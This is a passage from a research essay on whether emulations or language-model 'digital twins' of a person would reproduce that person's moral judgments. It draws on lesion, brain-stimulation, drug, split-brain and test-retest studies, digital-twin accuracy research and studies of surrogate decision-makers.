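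However, these patients are not simply less emotional. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that vmPFC patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled frustration. The damage also affects judgments outside sacrificial dilemmas. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that vmPFC patients tend to judge actions by their results and neglect the person's intentions.

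The corresponding error in an emulation would be a lost or badly functioning region. An emulation could show similar symptoms even with a perfect vmPFC, because this region acts partly through lower parts of the brain that produce the bodily responses in emotion. If the simulated body never responded, the emulated person might lose some of the same aversion to causing harm. The comparison is weaker for small errors, because the patients had extensive damage. We can't tell from their results what would happen if the whole region were present but its cells' properties were slightly wrong.

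The 12 patients with damage elsewhere matter here too, since their judgments did not differ detectably from those of healthy people. Losing brain tissue does not in itself change moral judgment, so the amount of an emulated brain that is wrong is a poor guide to how far its verdicts will be off. (A group of 12 could still hide a modest difference.)

Damage to another region, the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes, has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain approved of sacrificing one person for several less often than comparison participants did. The patients also showed more emotional arousal during the task. If an emulation had faults in both regions, the errors might offset each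 other, so that it gave a normal number of approvals on a set of dilemmas but weighed its reasons quite differently from the source person.

### Judging by intentions or by results

Most adults judge an action largely by what the person meant to do. They tend to excuse someone who puts poison in a friend's coffee believing it is sugar, but they condemn someone who puts in sugar believing it is poison, even though nobody is harmed.

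The right temporoparietal junction, an area near the right ear, helps people work out what others believe and intend. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested whether moral judgment depends on this area. They applied a magnetic field that briefly interferes with the cells below. In one experiment, eight people received the stimulation for 25 minutes and then judged a series of stories. In another, 12 people received half-second bursts as they made each judgment. Participants rated each action from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In one story, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she gets across unharmed.

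After stimulation, participants gave less weight to intentions. They judged failed attempts to cause harm more acceptable and, as Young told Live Science in *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, accidents less acceptable. According to MIT News, stimulating a control site made almost no difference, and Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, cautioned that the stimulation biases moral judgments but does not reverse them.

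Other laboratories have found related effects, though the details vary. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, passed a weak electric current through the junctions on both sides of the head. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, current in one direction reduced blame for failed attempts, while current in the other direction increased blame for harm that did occur. *Disruption on right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation affects moral judgment* (2021) again reports an effect of magnetic stimulation, with no difference between stories told in the first and third person. Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, point out that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments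 of attempted harm and sometimes mainly judgments of accidents. They suspect that the region has more than one function in moral judgment and that different experimental designs reveal different ones.

Timing also seems to matter. Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, gave people three magnetic pulses at one of several moments while they considered a dilemma. According to the review, pulses to the right temporoparietal junction 2.5 seconds into the decision made people less willing to sacrifice someone in impersonal dilemmas. Pulses at the same moment to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region higher up at the front of the brain, had the same effect in personal dilemmas.

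Stimulation of this kind resembles an emulation error that makes a region's activity noisy or badly timed. It matches such an error better than a lesion does in that the region is still there and still connected, but less well in that the disturbance wears off. A faulty emulation would have the same disturbance every day, so it would have more time to adapt and to form habits around the fault. The fault would probably also affect more than its moral judgments. Soutschek and Mattes (2025), in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, note that moral judgments require people to evaluate others' intentions, which is thought to depend on taking their perspective. An emulated person who did this badly might misread her colleagues long before anyone asked her for a moral judgment.

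### Cutting the connections between the hemispheres

A region can also be intact but poorly connected. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In *Abnormal moral reasoning in complete and partial callosotomy patients*, Miller, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2010) compared six people who had had this operation with 22 people without brain damage. Three of the six had a complete cut and three had a partial one. Participants heard stories in which someone's belief about the effects of an action was either right or wrong, and judged each action "permissible" or "forbidden".

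Miller and colleagues expected a complete cut between the hemispheres to disrupt moral judgment, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, while the right temporoparietal junction helps supply information about beliefs. The table gives the share of judgments that followed what the person in the story believed.

| Story | Comparison group | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expects harm, and harm occurs | 98% | 92% |
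| Expects no harm, and none occurs | 90% | 74% |
| Expects harm, but none occurs | 83% | 51% |
| Expects no harm, but harm occurs | 61% | 11% |

When belief and result disagreed, the patients followed the belief in 31% of their judgments on average, compared with 72% in the comparison group. Six members of the comparison group with the same level of education as the patients also followed beliefs much more often than the patients did. Two of the patients with complete cuts also had trouble with a test made up of ten stories in which someone says something tactless by mistake. One noticed six of the blunders and the other noticed four, while healthy participants noticed all ten.

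The patients with partial cuts did no better on the moral task, although brain scans suggested that the fibres from the right temporoparietal junction were still intact. Miller and colleagues suggest that this region may need to work with areas further forward before the information crosses to the other hemisphere. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, which reports on a newer group of patients, makes the finding more puzzling. It describes a patient whose surgeons spared only the splenium, at the rear end of the bundle. Patients with complete cuts showed clear signs of disconnection on tests of perception and cognition, but this patient showed none. The tests did not include moral judgment. If both results hold up, an emulation could pass ordinary tests of coordination between the hemispheres and still judge people in an unusual way.

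The split-brain patients are a fairly good analogy for an emulation with weakened or missing long-range connections. But random mistakes in matching up severed fibres would thin many bundles slightly, while surgeons cut all or a large part of one bundle. The near-complete operation suggests that a few surviving fibres can preserve much of a bundle's function.

Later work on one of the patients, J.W., indicates that the ability was still there. Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017), in *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres*, showed him wordless puppet shows and animations in which one character meant well and another did not. They asked him to point to the nicer character with either his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, or his right hand, which the left controls. When only intentions distinguished the characters, the right hemisphere chose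 the well-meaning one in 20 of 26 trials. The left hemisphere chose that character in 14 of 26, about what guessing would give. It also did no better than chance when the characters' results differed, perhaps because it did not take "who is nicer?" as a moral question.

J.W. could apparently judge by intention in one part of his brain, but he mostly ignored intention in his spoken answers. Likewise, a component of an emulation could work perfectly in isolation but have little influence on the emulated person's final written verdict.

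### Drugs that act on serotonin and dopamine

Drugs are probably the closest match to an emulation with correct wiring and wrong chemistry. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) studied citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens the effect of serotonin, and levodopa, which raises the level of dopamine. In one experiment, 89 healthy people took either citalopram or a placebo. In the other, 86 people took either levodopa or a placebo.

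Each participant made 172 choices, weighing an amount of money for themselves against a number of mildly painful electric shocks. The shocks would go to the participant in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. The researchers carried out one choice at the end, so the decisions had consequences.

Crockett and colleagues described these choices with a model. Leaving out its allowance for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the value of switching from one option to another is

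ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ measures aversion to harm. At κ = 0, a person accepts any number of shocks for a profit. As κ approaches 1, she gives up more and more money to prevent a single shock. She is indifferent when ΔV is zero, which makes her price per shock κ/(1 − κ). Each person has one κ for her own pain and another for the stranger's.

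People on a placebo demanded more money to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram raised the average price of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p, and of a shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p. Over the whole task, people on citalopram chose 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. Levodopa had a weaker effect, and the statistical evidence for it was also weaker (p = 0.04). It removed most of the extra concern for the stranger, and people who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on a placebo did.

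Neither drug changed the amount of current at which people felt pain, and the effect of citalopram did not come from general caution about pressing a button. The effect was larger in people who received more citalopram for their body weight, which is some evidence that a smaller chemical error causes a smaller change in judgment, at least within the range of doses tested. A verdict can still flip suddenly, because someone who required 44p per shock to a stranger, the placebo average, would accept an offer of 50p, while someone who required 73p, the citalopram average, would refuse it.

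An earlier experiment by Crockett's group, from 2010, supports the same conclusion. *Normal Human Variation* reports that people who had taken citalopram were less likely to approve of directly killing or harming one person to save several. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, a review, reports that modestly lowering serotonin removes people's usual tendency to hold back when they expect a bad outcome. An emulation that modelled serotonin's effects too weakly might therefore be more willing to cause harm than the original person, and one that modelled them too strongly might be more reluctant.

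However, the researchers gave participants a single dose and tested them at peak absorption. A constant error in an emulation would last for the whole reflection, though the mechanisms that regulate brain chemistry might partly compensate if the emulation modelled them well enough. Drugs also reach every part of the brain where they can act, whereas a modelling error might affect only one type of receptor.

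### Lesions linked to criminal behaviour

Some people begin to break the law after a brain injury. Their injuries are in many different places, but two injuries in different places can disturb the same network. In 2018, Darby and colleagues used lesion network mapping to look for what these injuries have in common. This method uses recordings of brain activity to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the injured location.

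*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* arrived at a similar map from people who became aggressive after an injury. It grouped the injuries by their connections, and one group, centred on the vmPFC, included 25 of the 30 people who had also committed crimes. Dugré and Potvin (2022), in *The origins of evil*, reanalysed the lesions of 17 people with acquired antisocial behaviour, using 655 other lesions for comparison and data from 143 brain-imaging studies. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* extended the approach to sexual offending. It reported that people who developed paedophilia after brain damage had injuries in varied places, but that 95% of the injuries fell within one network.

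For an emulation, this suggests that errors in different places could have similar moral effects if they disrupt the same network. Checking the vmPFC alone would miss an error elsewhere that reduced its influence. The comparison is limited, however. Researchers selected these cases for their behaviour, so they cannot show how often such damage leads to crime. Even so, 22 of the 47 people in the vmPFC group had no reported criminal behaviour. A crime is also an action, and may reflect poor self-control in someone who still believes that what she did was wrong. An emulated person who only has to think and write could have worse self-control than the source person and still reach the same verdict, provided she stayed focused on the work.

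### Damage in childhood and in adulthood

Koenigs's patients had grown up with healthy brains, and earlier research had found that people injured as adults keep their explicit knowledge of social and moral rules. Children with similar injuries may never acquire that knowledge properly. Anderson and colleagues drew attention to this in 1999 by studying people whose prefrontal damage dated from early life. In 2014, Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported that people injured in childhood were more likely to approve of harming others for selfish reasons, whereas Koenigs's patients had uniformly rejected such harm. According to the review *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to the vmPFC and neighbouring areas before the age of 16 can lead to indifference to future consequences and severe antisocial behaviour that repeated attempts fail to correct.

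The likely explanation is that people learn morality partly through their emotions. A child who hits her brother sees him cry, feels bad and remembers. If she never feels bad, she can still learn the words of the rule against hitting, but she has less reason to care about it and less help in working out where it applies. An adult who loses these feelings can rely for a long time on what she learned from them.

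Missing connections seem to matter in childhood as well. According to INS (2024), a conference abstract from the International Neuropsychological Society, people born without all or part of the corpus callosum have difficulty with complex reasoning and with imagining the consequences of situations, even when their general intelligence is normal. The abstract also cites an earlier study that found effects on their moral reasoning.

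A newly started emulation resembles the adult patients, because the scan captures moral knowledge that the source person acquired with a healthy brain. Even if its emotional machinery is faulty, the emulation can still state her principles, recognise obvious wrongs and answer most questions as she would, so its builders might conclude that it is accurate. But as what it learns through the faulty machinery replaces what the scan recorded, its situation gradually becomes more like the injured child's.

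This comparison has limits. A child starts with almost no moral knowledge, whereas the emulated person has a lifetime of it, along with books and perhaps colleagues to remind her. The adult patients are encouraging here, since they still knew the rules when researchers tested them. But nobody has followed such a patient for nearly as long as the proposed reflection would last. The patients also live among healthy people who object when they behave badly. Copies of the emulated person would share her fault, so they would be less likely to object.

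### Small samples and quick answers

Most of these studies are small, though the drug experiments had larger samples. The main results on lesions and magnetic stimulation come from groups of six, eight and 12 people, and Steckler and colleagues tested one person. Small studies produce erratic estimates, and the published estimates tend to be too large because journals are more likely to print striking results than null ones. The findings about vmPFC damage deserve more confidence than the rest because ten studies found effects in the same direction, though their exact odds ratios are uncertain.

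Brain stimulation has modest effects when the results of many experiments are combined. *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior* is a meta-analysis of experiments that used weak electric currents. Current intended to excite a region increased behaviour that benefits others by 0.16 standard deviations, and current intended to inhibit a region reduced it by 0.24. A change of 0.16 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. In a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between studies, the inhibiting effect was 0.19 and only borderline significant. These figures cover many regions and tasks, so they don't measure how much the right temporoparietal junction contributes to moral judgment. But they are a reason for caution about claims like the one in the 2015 post *Human Minds are Fragile* that very slight tampering transforms people's moral intuitions.

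The tasks are also narrow. In sacrificial dilemmas, people judge whether to kill one person to save several, which is a small and unusual part of ethics. They may approve of the sacrifice because they feel less for the victim, rather than because they care more about everyone's welfare. Most of the dilemmas were hypothetical, and people might act differently if lives were at stake. Crockett and colleagues used real money and pain, but the choices in their study had little to do with principles.

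The largest difference between these experiments and reflection is speed. Koenigs and colleagues allowed up to 25 seconds for the final question, and Miller's participants answered aloud after hearing each story. The researchers never asked participants to defend a judgment against objections, sleep on it, or work out what else it committed them to. The experiments measure the first answers from which reflection starts, and even a healthy person's first answers vary somewhat from one occasion to the next.

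### Whether reflection would correct the change

Reflection may carry these changes into a person's moral principles. People test moral principles partly by asking whether the consequences seem acceptable. If a principle implies that one may push a stranger off a bridge, the source person might reject it because the act feels so wrong to her. An emulation with a weaker aversion to harm would keep the principle, apply it to new cases and build further principles on it. A small difference in their first reactions could then become a large difference in their ethical theories, even if every step of the reasoning is sound.

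J.W. illustrates how someone can use reasoning to defend a faulty judgment. In one of Miller's stories, a waitress serves sesame seeds to a customer in the false belief that they will cause a harmful allergic reaction. J.W. called this permissible and, after a moment, added without prompting that sesame seeds are tiny and don't hurt anybody. In Steckler's study, he explained one choice by saying that girls with blonde hair cannot be trusted. Miller and colleagues thought that he sensed something was wrong with his answers, yet he defended them. Healthy people also invent justifications, and an emulated person with centuries to reflect could invent very good ones.

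However, Miller and colleagues note in the same study that family members mostly report no change in split-brain patients' personality or mental abilities, which is hard to explain if the patients ignore intentions in daily life. They think the patients probably compensate when they have more time. A fast, automatic process for inferring other people's thoughts may fail while a slower, deliberate one still works. They compare this with high-functioning autistic children, who use language and logic to make up for difficulty in understanding beliefs. Moral reflection allows plenty of time for slow processes, so it might correct this kind of error almost completely.

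How well such repair works probably depends on the error. If the emulated person tends to overlook intentions, she can follow a rule she already accepts and ask in every case what the agent believed, and a colleague can point out when she forgets. An error in how much she cares about something is harder to detect, because no accepted rule sets how many pence a stranger's pain is worth. Crockett's participants had no obvious sign that anything had changed. Citalopram raised the price of a shock by about two-thirds, yet neither drug produced a change in reported feelings that remained significant after correction for the number of feelings tested. To detect a change like that, the emulated person would need to compare her choices with a record of the source person's.

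Even with such a record, the emulated person would have to decide which reaction to trust. Some people think a strong aversion to pushing someone off a bridge is a moral insight, and others regard it as a bias that careful thought should remove. If the source person would have discarded the aversion, an emulation that never felt it might reach the same conclusion with less effort. If the source person would have kept it, the emulated person might read about it in her records, understand exactly what it was, and see no reason to want it back.

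## How consistently people, and models of them, repeat their moral judgments

People don't always agree with themselves on moral questions. Someone who thinks on Monday that one person should die to save five may think the opposite a week later, without having heard a new argument. The noise floor of her judgments is how much they vary when nothing relevant has changed. If an emulation disagrees with her only as often as she disagrees with herself, the disagreements alone don't show that it is inaccurate. Psychologists have measured the noise floor mainly by asking the same people the same questions more than once.

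### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each action from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again. The researchers had changed the characters' names so that people would be less likely to remember the stories.

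Participants changed 49% of their ratings. About half of these changes only made an opinion stronger or weaker, but 14% of all judgments crossed the middle of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. Their frequency ranged from 8% in a transplant dilemma to 20% in one about gas. 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments, so most of the reversals did not come from a few indecisive people.

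A change of mind isn't noise if the person had a good reason for it, so the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. If arguments had persuaded people to change their judgments, the new judgments should mostly have lasted. But *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that people who had changed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. About 16% of participants said they had changed their minds about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these participants accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People can forget their reasons, but most of this variation was probably noise.

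People's answers to dilemmas like these don't seem unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another. The correlation between the first two rounds averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second ratings followed the first perfectly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people respond to general moral statements. Its correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas directly with questionnaire items and found the answers about equally stable.

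### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions many times, because two rounds can show that someone changed her answer but not which answer she usually gives. Participants had to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependants they had, how long they had waited, how much they could work afterwards and how overweight they were.

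Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled. The researchers analysed the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. They defined stability on a pair as the share of times a person chose whichever patient she chose more often.

Average stability was above 99% on the three pairs about which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on the three that divided people. Individual scores on the divisive pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated pair. The measure slightly overstates how stable inconsistent people are. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

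Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to alter it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds in one pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual answers. Answers were least stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. A small error in an emulation is also most likely to change the answer in these close calls.

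Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact about the patients. Some people came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought, and the researchers point out that they can't tell which from the choices alone.

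Interviews show that some changes in moral judgment come from reasoning. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that a few participants changed their view of which facts were relevant while explaining their choices. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. An emulation should reproduce this kind of change, because it is how reflection starts.

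### How often two exact copies would agree

A person's own inconsistency limits how often any copy can match her answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person and her exact copy each give her usual answer 90% of the time, varying independently. They agree when both give the usual answer (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both give the other one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so even an exact copy matches her only 82% of the time.

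| How often the person gives her usual answer | How often an exact copy agrees with her | How often a model that always gives her usual answer agrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 86% | 76% | 86% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows that 82% is a limit for exact copies but not for every model. A model that leaves out a person's noise can match her more often than she matches herself, as with the emulation that always concludes A. A score above 82% is therefore a reason to suspect that the model is more predictable than the person.

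These percentages also help to compare the two kinds of experiment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed 14% of their judgments between two rounds, which corresponds to giving their usual answer about 92% of the time (leaving aside ratings in the middle of the scale). Boerstler's figure for divisive pairs is lower, at 86% to 88%, although subtracting 14% from 100% would make the two results look about the same. Because stability varied between people, and many hardly ever changed their answers, exact copies of the participants would agree with them about 80% of the time on the pair with 86% average stability, rather than the 76% calculated from that average.

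Small amounts of noise matter when a conclusion depends on many judgments. If someone gives her usual answer 90% of the time on each of 20 unrelated questions, an exact copy of her has only about a 2% chance of matching her answers on all 20. On average, they would disagree on three or four.

Retesting people is an imperfect substitute for rerunning an emulation from a saved state. A restarted emulation would remember nothing of its earlier run, but participants may remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent. That would make the human noise floor look too low. However, participants also live through a week between the tests and may be tired or unhappy at the second. An emulation restarted in the same surroundings would not have that extra variation.

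### The order and wording of questions

Some changes in moral judgment have a known cause that few people would accept as a reason, such as the order in which the cases were presented. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

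Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone used a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) to rate two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one death. One was to flip a switch that sent the boxcar down a side track. The other was either to push a man into its path or to drop him there by pulling a lever.

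People who saw the switch case first gave flipping the switch an average rating of 3.2, while those who saw it second gave it 4.2. Ratings of pushing the man changed much less with order. Order therefore affected whether people saw any moral difference between the two acts. Of those who saw the switch first, 24% gave both acts the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between definitely saving 200 and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of the philosophers took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people saved, compared with 79% when they were worded in terms of deaths.

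Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the questions, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. The effects were also not detectably smaller among ethics specialists, or among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. Brief reflection is very different from a century of it, but these results count against assuming that training and a willingness to reflect will remove arbitrary influences.

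The evidence about principles is more mixed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers accepted it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The follow-up found no such difference. However, 22% of philosophers whose set of cases included the push thought harming someone face to face was better than harming them impersonally, compared with 32% of those whose set included the lever instead. A long reflection is more likely to end in principles than in ratings of single cases, so it matters whether these effects are real.

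Schwitzgebel and Cushman mainly compared people who saw different versions. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such comparisons alone can't accurately estimate the size of framing effects, so they tested the same people under different wordings. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies with 719 participants that people can reverse their view of which of two acts is morally worse depending on how researchers ask.

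If the order in which a person hears arguments affects her moral judgments, it should affect an accurate emulation of her just as much. If both heard the same arguments in the same order, this effect would not make them disagree. An emulation that ignored order might seem wiser than she is, but it would sometimes reach conclusions that she would not.

### Digital twins

Nobody can compare a human emulation with the noise floor yet, but researchers have made the comparison for language models instructed to answer as a particular person would. These "digital twins" are simulations, not emulations, because they use only what people say about themselves. They show how well a low-fidelity model can do.

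An influential early attempt came from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. The first version of the work reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this was not the share of answers the model got right. It was a normalised score:

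normalised accuracy = how often the model matches the person ÷ how often the person matches herself two weeks later.

Dividing by the person's own consistency is reasonable, because a model shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict noise, but the resulting score can sound better than it is. The table's figures come from a revised version of the work with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column divides each figure by 79.5%, the participants' own consistency.

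| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and politics | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same information, with a different model trained on other participants' answers to the questions | 75.2% | 95% |

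Giving everybody the same answer scores 75%, and matching the person's own consistency scores 100%. The 92% achieved with the interviews and surveys therefore covers about two-thirds of the distance between them. A model can also score above 100%. If someone gives her usual answer to a two-way question 90% of the time, a model that always gives that answer would score 110%.

Most of the survey questions were about attitudes, but Park and colleagues also had participants play five games for real money, in which they could share with a stranger, trust one or betray one. Choices in these games are closer to moral behaviour, and the interviews and surveys did not help to predict them. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on that information were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own second choices differed from their first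 by 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A model of a person specified mainly by her own account of her principles might have the same problem.

### New questions and distorted twins

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) is a larger dataset for building twins. It contains answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences, which took each person about two and a half hours. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from these answers scored about 72% on other questions, or 88% after normalisation.

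Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as views on hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. They scored accuracy by how close each prediction was to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

| Information the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the people |
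|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's ordinary answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy. They improved the correlation more. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. But it was still low, at 0.20, and the best of the alternative models and settings that the researchers tried reached only 0.23.

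Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the participants they represented. They relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for participants who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. They tended to show more trust in people and a more favourable view of technology than the participants' answers did. They were also too rational and too well informed, so they lacked some ordinary errors of judgment.

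Among the morally relevant questions, the twins did relatively well on those about conflict and helping others. They did worse on politics and on questions where some answers are more socially acceptable than others, apparently because they tended to give the more acceptable answer. This is a serious weakness in a model of someone's ethics, because the person's disagreements with socially accepted opinion may be an important part of her views.

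Newer methods have reduced some of these distortions. In the revised work by Park and colleagues, predictions based on interviews and surveys matched the actual person 73% of the time and a model with no information about her 64% of the time. Predictions based only on demographic facts matched the person 61% of the time and the uninformed model 75% of the time. Seven of eight measured distortions shrank by roughly half, but the excessive rationality in the money games did not. The two groups of researchers also set different tasks, and predicting someone's attitudes from her other attitudes may be easier than predicting what she will do in a new experiment.

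*Synthetic Personalities* calls every digital twin lossy by design, because no set of answers fully captures a person. The twin behaves as someone similar to that person might. This may be enough for market research, but it isn't enough for an indirect definition of values if similar people can reach different verdicts.

### Predicting one person's moral choices

The digital twin studies contain few explicitly moral questions, so the kidney choices are a more direct test. Keswani and colleagues trained separate models on some of each participant's choices and used them to predict the rest. With one modeling method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable answers and decision patterns than for those with the most stable ones. Some of this difference was unavoidable, since even a perfect model can't predict noise. But in three of the four tests, errors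 for the least stable participants also became more common as time passed after training, which suggests that some of them were changing in lasting ways that their models didn't capture.

The researchers also trained GPT-2, an old and small language model, on all the participants' answers together. It predicted individuals' answers less well than their own models did, even though everyone was answering the same kind of question.

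Matching a group is easier than matching an individual because errors about individuals can cancel out. In Park and colleagues' study, the participants and their simulations also took part in five experiments, including one on how a person's apparent intentions affect blame. The simulations based on interviews and surveys largely reproduced which experiments had larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. A model can therefore look accurate when groups are compared without being a good model of anyone in them.

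### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can't decide about her own treatment, doctors usually ask a relative or friend, called a surrogate, to choose as she would have. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked surrogates to predict the answers.

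*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. *I Wish I Knew* also reports that planning ahead does not reliably make people better at predicting their partners' preferences. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which gives a median accuracy of 71% for its group of studies, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

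Even these percentages can exaggerate how well surrogates know the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a test of 200 patient-surrogate pairs using four imaginary stroke scenarios. In the first, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would choose a drug called tPA or no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient could have been right 97.5% of the time by always predicting yes. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused it. Across the four scenarios, agreement averaged 76.5%. Kappa, a measure that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, never rose above 0.18.

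Some of surrogates' mistakes are systematic too. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates try to respect their partners' wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. It suggests that differences between partners' attitudes to risk may explain some of the errors. A wife who is more cautious than her husband might keep choosing more cautious treatments than he would, even while sincerely trying to follow his wishes.

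Some ethicists want to help surrogates with a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that estimates which treatment a patient would want. A proposed personalised version would learn from the patient's own writing and past decisions, making it a kind of digital twin. There is commercial interest in such tools, and Keswani and colleagues disclose that their co-author Sinnott-Armstrong owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five said they would not use one because they decide according to the patient's best interests rather than what she would have chosen. Surrogates also worried that hospitals might use the predictions to deny people expensive care.

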